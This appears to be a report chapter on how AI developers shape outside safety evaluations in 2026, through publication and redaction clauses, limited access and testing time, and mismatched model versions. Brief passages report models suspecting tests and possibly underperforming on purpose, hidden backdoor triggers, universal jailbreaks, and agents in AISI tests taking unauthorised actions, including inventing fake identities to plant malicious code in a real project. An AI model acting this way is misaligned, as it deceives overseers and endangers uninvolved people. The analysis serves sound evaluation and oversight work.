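These trials are old, and the main figure combines a right to disapprove with a much weaker right to review. The study also doesn't show how often companies used their rights. But it is good evidence that a reader can't infer freedom to publish from an article that mentions no restrictions, or even from the authors' own statement. A rater of AI evaluations would do better to look for the wording of the publication clause.

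### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

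Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter the same month: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. Protection from retaliation matters for publication too, because evaluators might not use a right to publish if the developer can deny them access afterwards.

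Privately, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the discussions. The two people said the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

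These sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract. Its language, already in use, can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This is the third degree of control in the table.

Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The replies leave much of the story undisputed, because Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve new evaluators' reports and OpenAI didn't deny seeking approval over the facts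 in reports.

Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the terms for METR's team inside the company. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

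NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes what outside evaluators may publish at each of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, at the top level, has similar rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

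An evaluator at the lowest level needs Anthropic's goodwill both to publish and to move up, so it has a reason to write first reports that are easy to approve. A trial period for newcomers is still understandable, since an evaluator that doesn't know a company's systems may misread them. Requiring approval is also easier to defend for reports on biological weapons than for most subjects, because a careless report could help someone build one, though a narrow right to redact dangerous details would prevent that too.

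### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They don't all have the same terms.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the conditions of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks to study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce can say so if the restrictions meaningfully affect its conclusions.

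The evaluator also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If its staff find a serious problem only in that model, the public report will leave the problem out. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone other than the company's managers will know about the problem, but the public will know only that the restriction existed.

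Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has four months for its work with OpenAI and plans two reports. Under the terms quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

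Apollo also agreed not to publish what staff say in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo needs either OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence, such as the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and a formal attestation is stronger evidence than a casual remark. But a company is probably least willing to confirm the remarks that embarrass it most. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such conditions publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

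Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. That work seems closer to consulting than to public evaluation, so a rater should be careful about treating the four firms' projects as equivalent.

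Critics thought the agreements fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

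Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's influence over who does the work, because in many cases the company approves each team member. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce's terms are somewhat less sweeping than the criticism suggests. Embedded staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But if OpenAI rejected the most sceptical candidate on security grounds, readers would have no obvious way to tell.

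Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also proposed a broader investigation than OpenAI agreed to, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Evaluators can't report on questions they never got to investigate, so an agreed scope can keep a finding from being published even if nothing is redacted.

### How METR reports redactions

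METR begins its reports with a short statement about what the developer removed. The most striking example is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

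Readers of this statement know that the conclusions rest mainly on evidence outsiders can't check. This matters more than usual here because METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Under RoB 2's scheme, such a report would probably deserve a rating of "some concerns" for publication control, even though METR was completely open about the problem and there is no sign that Anthropic changed the conclusion.

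On the same day, METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which made the more reassuring statement that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

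METR had read the private version of that risk report, so it could also compare it with the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company's own estimate. Outsiders learned this only because METR could both read the private version and publish the comparison.

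METR has used similar statements elsewhere, including in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It also tries to show readers which of its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version of the report under review when it prepared its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and it tried to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its judgement.

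Evaluators can't always write such a statement. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions. These terms differ from the standard practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, although METR and Redwood expected more openness in future.

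The 2026 arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | What the developer can block or remove | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The report, by refusing approval | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered |
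| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody has confirmed | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

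### The case for confidentiality

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on the speed of research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that describing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. If he is right, full publication would have done harm unrelated to Anthropic's reputation. Readers can't judge this without the evidence, but METR can, which is why the right to say whether a redaction was justified is so valuable.

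Keeping other information secret is easier to justify, because a report on hacking may contain working attack methods and a report on biology may contain steps towards making a weapon.

Attackers also target evaluators that hold such material. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

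Confidentiality also gives evaluators more access, because developers would show them less if they could publish anything they saw. METR needed inside access to measure the speed of Anthropic's research, because the evidence included unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. A heavily redacted report based on internal data may be more informative than an unrestricted one based on press releases.

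A trade secret can also be safety evidence. Rivals want to know how much computing power is behind a model, for example, but that information may also help an evaluator judge how capable the next model will be. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but no right to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control, publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and state whether redactions are material to its conclusions. A rating tool could use the same distinction. Redacting a working exploit shouldn't count against a result, but a right to remove "any non-public information" should, unless the evaluator can say what kind of evidence is missing and how much the result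 depends on it.

### Holding back to keep access

Evaluators may also soften a report even when no clause requires it. METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this after they investigated a serious security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to three visits totaling six days. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which came out in August.

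In their statement on redactions, METR and Redwood said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

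The motive was partly public-spirited, since everyone would learn less if developers stopped inviting investigators. But the effect on a reader could be the same as if OpenAI had demanded the changes. "The monitor missed three of ten attacks" and "the monitor caught most attacks" can describe the same test. An evaluator can choose the second, gentler wording and still honestly report that it left out no important fact. Such changes are most likely to favour the developer, and they affect the written claim more than the score.

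Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Developers' employees may feel similar pressure. Zvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the METR and Redwood investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, colleagues who heard about them may now tell an embedded assessor less. The three researchers think the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

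If the tool marks down evaluators who admit to this pressure, as METR and Redwood did, later evaluators will keep quiet and get a better rating. It is fairer to rate the evaluator's situation, because an evaluator that needs the developer's invitation for its next project is under this pressure whether or not it says so.

Evaluators could let readers see some of the developer's influence by publishing earlier versions. When Anthropic revised its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. METR advised readers to rely on the first review, which covered the report as METR had originally received it. In that review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but argued that Anthropic's alignment tests might be weaker than they looked, because the model may have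 detected that it was being tested. An evaluator could also publish the developer's comments on its own drafts and list the changes it made in response.

### Missing reports

If a developer makes an outside team replace "nine of forty" with "some tasks", the report is distorted, but a rater can see that the number is missing, ask about the contract and rate the result at higher risk of bias. If the developer blocks the report altogether, there is no result to rate, and the remaining reports give a distorted picture, as happened when trials of Tamiflu went unpublished.

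Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and knows that a test gives the right verdict 80% of the time. After one reassuring report, the reader should put the chance that the model is safe at 80%. If the developer instead commissioned five such tests from different evaluators, whose errors are independent, and allowed only one reassuring report to appear, that chance is only about 60%. Five tests of a dangerous model would produce at least one reassuring verdict about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and five tests of a safe model almost always would.

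The published report could be identical in both cases, and its authors might not know that the other four tests took place. If their contract gave the developer a veto over publication, a rater would know that other reports might be missing, but not how many. To find out, someone has to compare the published reports with a list of the tests that evaluators began.

Advance registration would provide that list. Before starting, the evaluator would enter the developer's name, the type of test and the expected publication date. Anyone could then look for overdue reports. If developers object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model, the registry could keep the entry sealed until launch, or for a fixed period if the model is never launched. An evaluator whose contract forbids it to mention the work would need the developer's consent to register, so contracts would have to require registration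 from the start.

The announcements of autumn 2026 already help readers notice some missing reports, though only by accident. Apollo Research has said it will publish two reports on OpenAI, and Transluce has promised to report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. SecureBio's review of the August risk report is also public knowledge, although Anthropic has to approve it. If any of these fails to appear in 2027, readers will know to ask why. They would have no reason to ask about an evaluation that neither side had announced.

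## Limits on access and testing time

An evaluator that is free to publish all its findings is still limited by its testing time and tools. Suppose two equally skilled teams test the coding model on its forty hacking tasks. One team has five days and only a chat window, and sees the model solve four tasks. The other has a month and permission to fine-tune the model, and sees it solve eleven. If the developer gives access only to the first team, the score stays below the limit of seven, even though nobody graded an answer unfairly or removed anything from the report.

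### Access, information and time

People often use "access" to mean several different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

Access to the model itself can be divided into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. With grey-box access, they can also see part of how the model works and change it in some ways, for example by fine-tuning it on their own data. With white-box access, they can read and alter all of the model's internal calculations.

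Deeper access can save time. If a model answers a multiple-choice question about viruses correctly half the time, an evaluator with black-box access could estimate that rate by asking 100 times, but the standard error would still be 5 percentage points. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which give the model's probability for each possible next word, so the evaluator can see the chance of each answer after asking once. This helps much less with hacking tasks, where success may depend on thousands of steps.

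Some faults, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes a model misbehave. Evaluators who can only send prompts would have to guess the phrase. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators who can see the model's gradients (measures of how sensitive its output is to each part of the input) can instead search for signs of a backdoor.

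Information about the model covers its training data, the set-up in which customers will use it, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot of each. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. If true, even this short statement is useful, because it rules out the possibility that OpenAI's own team had found far stronger abilities without disclosing them. Full internal reports and transcripts would let evaluators check the developer's tests for mistakes.

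Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels, which they match to the EU code of practice's standards for "appropriate" access. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information (examples) | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including the chain of thought, earlier checkpoints and a version without refusal training | Instructions the deployed model runs under; topics left out of training; brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
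| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluators define | Full internal reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the result |

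Even AL1, the lowest level, requires 20 business days, so the scheme has no level for a week of black-box testing, the kind of test that outside evaluators have often had to make do with. A rating tool that borrowed this scheme would need at least one more level below AL1.

A developer can't fully make up for one limit on evaluators by being generous elsewhere. Access to log-probabilities can partly offset a short testing window because evaluators need fewer repeated runs. But a team with only a week won't have time to study hundreds of pages about the training data, and documentation won't reveal a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about.

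In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders white-box access to a closed model or more than 20 business days to test one. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. Developers had already offered several parts of AL2, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which suggests this level is practical.

### How long evaluators get

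In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had more time with OpenAI's GPT-5 that year, receiving access four weeks before release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

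Access can also change from one release to the next. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and engaged outside evaluators. AISI got no access before the launch. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision. By November AISI had access again. AISI, METR and an organisation called Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

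Without a pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, there is no result to rate, as with a blocked report. AISI could still test the model later if Anthropic agreed, but Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute missed the period when its findings could have changed the safeguards before launch. In 2025 Anthropic had shown government researchers its systems at several stages of development and changed its defences in response to what they found.

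Evaluators sometimes find a problem but get no chance to check the fix. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked.

In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, half the time that AL1 requires. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It called its evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. This seems sensible with so little time, because a modest claim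 is less likely to mislead even if the testing was incomplete.

### Why short tests miss dangerous abilities

A single success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but repeated failures can't rule it out, however many there are. A short test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to detect one the model doesn't have.

Suppose the outside team runs one of the hacking tasks *n* times and the model fails every time. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. The upper bound is therefore about 10% after 30 failures in a row and about 1% after 300.

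By the same reasoning, a team can easily miss a rare success. If the model solves the task in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate if all fail | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 18% |
| 30 | 10% | 45% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 98% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8% |

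A 2% success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying without getting caught. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 20 successes.

How many attempts a team can make depends partly on the developer's terms. If each attempt takes eight hours and the developer lets the team run 20 at a time, ten attempts at each of the forty tasks would take nearly seven days, running day and night. Two hundred attempts at each would take 133 days. If the team discovers on the fifth day that one of its tools was broken, a one-week window will close before it can repeat the attempts.

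The question about a dangerous ability is often whether the model can do the task at all. If the true success rate is 2%, 82% of teams making ten attempts would see no success, and any that concluded the model can't do the task would be underestimating it. If the aim were instead to estimate the success rate, too few attempts would add only random error, since the results of many teams would still average 2%. A rater therefore has to compare the number of attempts with the claim. A team can accurately report no successes in ten attempts and add that the true rate could be as high as 26%, but it would be misleading to report that the model can't do the task.

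The calculation also applies only to the set-up that the team used, and finding a better one takes time. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, the institute could run automated tests in a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report, but it had little confidence that these brought out a model's full abilities. Tests with hand-crafted elicitation took one to two weeks. Full attacks by experts, or studies of how much a model helps human users, could take several weeks.

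AISI planned to start with quick tests and move on to slower ones if the results were surprising or worrying. With one week of access, testers may get a surprising result too late to run the slower tests.

### What more effort, time and information reveal

AISI's hacking tests provide some of the clearest measurements of what a larger token budget can reveal. One test is a 32-step network attack, like the one used to test Kimi K3, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports results for budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber were still improving rapidly beyond one million tokens and completed the whole attack in their best attempts. A tester who stopped every model at one million tokens would have underestimated the newest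 ones most.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, and in that work it capped them at 2.5 million tokens. Shah (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the cap helps with comparing models but understates what they can do. A fixed budget may be enough for one generation of models and far too small for the next. METR has found a similar trend in tests of AI research skills. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

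Testing safeguards also takes longer than it used to. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in earlier models and several hours in a later generation, about 40 times as long. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A team with only one hour would probably have defeated the older safeguards and reported that the newer ones held.

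Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and white-box access comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can freely inspect and modify them. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which evaluators who manipulated a model's internals found dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. The same is probably true of closed models, but outsiders haven't had the access to find out.

Seeing a model's reasoning helps evaluators interpret its failures. If the coding model fails a hacking task, its chain of thought may show that it refused, misread the instructions or suspected a test. Such suspicion is a growing problem. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. An evaluator who sees only the final answers may mistake a refusal or a deliberately poor attempt for a lack of ability. However, there appears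 to be no good estimate of how much access to the reasoning typically changes a score.

METR's investigation into the speed of Anthropic's research shows how inside information can change a result. It lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and was not a test of one model. Anthropic had reported in a system card that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7, while METR estimated 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models. The difference is small given METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the extra information made the result less reassuring.

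METR also looked for obstacles that might slow Anthropic's progress over the next year, and its understanding of them changed several times during the investigation. A team that left after two weeks might have published a view that it would have abandoned with more time.

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment that gives equally skilled teams different amounts of time or different kinds of access to the same model. The existing evidence suggests that tighter limits usually hide abilities, but a rater can't use it to work out how many points to add to a score after a one-week test.

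### When limits make a model look more dangerous

A hurried team may tune its prompts on the same tasks it uses for the final score. AISI warns that this overestimates a model's abilities, and it keeps separate tasks for the two purposes. A hurried team may also count successes that aren't genuine. For example, a model could finish a hacking task without hacking anything if someone accidentally left a password in a file. Charnock and colleagues expect longer access to reduce false alarms because evaluators can repeat more tests and learn more about the model.

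Evaluators who test a model before release may also get a version that differs from the final one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's test of an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was better at AI research than the released version. A high score for the early version would overstate the risk from the released model. A longer testing period can make this problem worse, because evaluators have to start earlier and the developer may keep changing the model while they work.

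Overestimates of danger are probably more likely than underestimates to be caught before publication, because a developer has more reason to check an alarming score for mistakes than a low one.

### Security and staff time

Developers have real security reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, tampering, stolen login details and access that continues after the test ends. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and Google supported the project. They think these risks remain poorly understood, and that as a result developers restrict access and evaluators lack information they need.

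Outside testing can also endanger people who aren't involved in it. In the summer of 2026, AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in ten of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5. According to Ticong, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in its security controls had contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests while it tightened containment.

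Security justifies some limits better than others. It's a good reason to refuse outsiders a copy of the model, or to insist that they test the model's hacking ability on a sealed network. It's a weaker reason to give them five days instead of 20, since a dishonest evaluator could misuse an unprotected model on the first day. Developers can also let evaluators run many kinds of analysis remotely without handing over the model's parameters. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought testing on the developer's premises would be better still but wasn't yet feasible. By autumn 2026, some METR staff had office space at Anthropic.

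Short windows probably have more to do with launch dates and staff time. Someone at the company has to set up the accounts, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to reduce this work. Evaluators can prepare too. AISI designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before access begins. It has also considered doing most of its testing on a similar model that is available earlier, though it is unclear how similar the two models would have to be.

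A limit can bias a result even when there is a good reason for it. A rater can accept that a developer had to refuse fine-tuning for security reasons and still rate the result at higher risk of bias, because the evaluators may have missed what fine-tuning would have revealed.

### Limits that evaluators set themselves

Some limits come from the evaluator rather than the developer. AISI chose its own cap of 2.5 million tokens. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window and estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a human at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that METR was reaching the limits of its methods. Without harder tasks, a longer window would probably not have helped much.

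It seems better for this domain to include only the limits that the developer or sponsor could have lifted, and to leave the evaluator's own shortcomings to a separate domain on elicitation, which a full rating tool would need anyway. One reason to combine them is that if a hacking score is too low, readers will underestimate the model whether the developer cut off access or the evaluator ran out of money. But a combined rating would treat a developer that offered two months of full access to a poorly equipped team the same as one that gave an expert team three days. It would no longer measure developer influence, and readers couldn't tell from it what to fix.

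Limits set by the sponsor can be hard to tell apart from limits the evaluator chose. If a developer supplies free tokens for a test, the number of tokens may determine how many attempts the evaluator makes. An evaluator that expects to get only a week may also plan a week's work, then truthfully report that it finished everything it had planned. A rater would need to know what the evaluator would have done with more time and what access it asked for, which Transluce has promised to report.

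## Which model version and which safeguards were tested

Even a thorough test can mislead readers who use a different version of the model, or the same version with different settings. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation had tested GPT-6 Astra on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 by the time OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard harness (the set of tools a model can use on a task) and 99.9% with a more powerful one, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Both scores are accurate, so a headline that names only the model could use either.

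### What a score belongs to

A score applies to a configuration, meaning a particular version of a model with particular settings. At least seven things determine the configuration, and each can differ between the test and the product.

| Part of the configuration | How the test and the product can differ | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Evaluators test a version from a month before launch, and training continues | Little, unless the developer identifies both versions |
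| System prompt (standing instructions that the model gets before the user's message) | The product has instructions to refuse hacking requests, and the test had none | Usually little |
| Safeguards | Filters are off in the test and on for the public, or the reverse | Something, by sending harmful requests |
| Tools | The model can run code in the test but not in the product | Usually the product's tools, but not the test's |
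| Reasoning budget | The developer tests at a setting that it doesn't sell | Only what the developer discloses about the test |
| Number of attempts | The test counts a task as solved if one attempt in ten succeeds, while a customer tries once | Only what the report discloses |
| Date | The developer changes something after the test and keeps the product's name | That behaviour changed, but often not why |

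The version of the test matters too. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick every correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives their scores in that format as 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation for the harder one. But a reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 knew no more about troubleshooting virology experiments than o1.

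Even network faults can affect a score. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes testing xAI's Grok 4 on 48 very hard mathematics problems in July 2025. Connection errors interrupted eight of them, and Epoch generally counted such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved all eight interrupted problems, which is unlikely.

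### Why only the developer may know

A product name often covers a series of models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. An evaluator who reports testing "deepseek-chat" therefore needs to give the test date to identify the model, and readers still need DeepSeek's records to match that date to a version.

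Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to keep using one fixed version. Only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Setting a model's temperature to zero makes its answers less random, but the company can still replace the model.

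Outsiders also can't see the system prompt, the filters or the routing, which determines which model handles a request. None of the nine companies disclosed the routing in the model's responses. An evaluator with early access is in much the same position, because it connects to whatever the developer has set up and may have to take the developer's word that a filter is off or that the model is the one due for release.

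Researchers have developed ways to detect changes in a model's behaviour from outside, but these methods can't identify which version produced a score in a system card. Contract terms can also discourage outsiders from checking. Six of the nine companies either restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that could put off evaluators.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, but a different version of the model took second place on Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard also known as LMArena. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Meta acknowledged using an "experimental chat version", which it may have tuned to give the detailed, neatly formatted answers that human voters like. After adjustment for length and formatting, the experimental version fell to fifth place.

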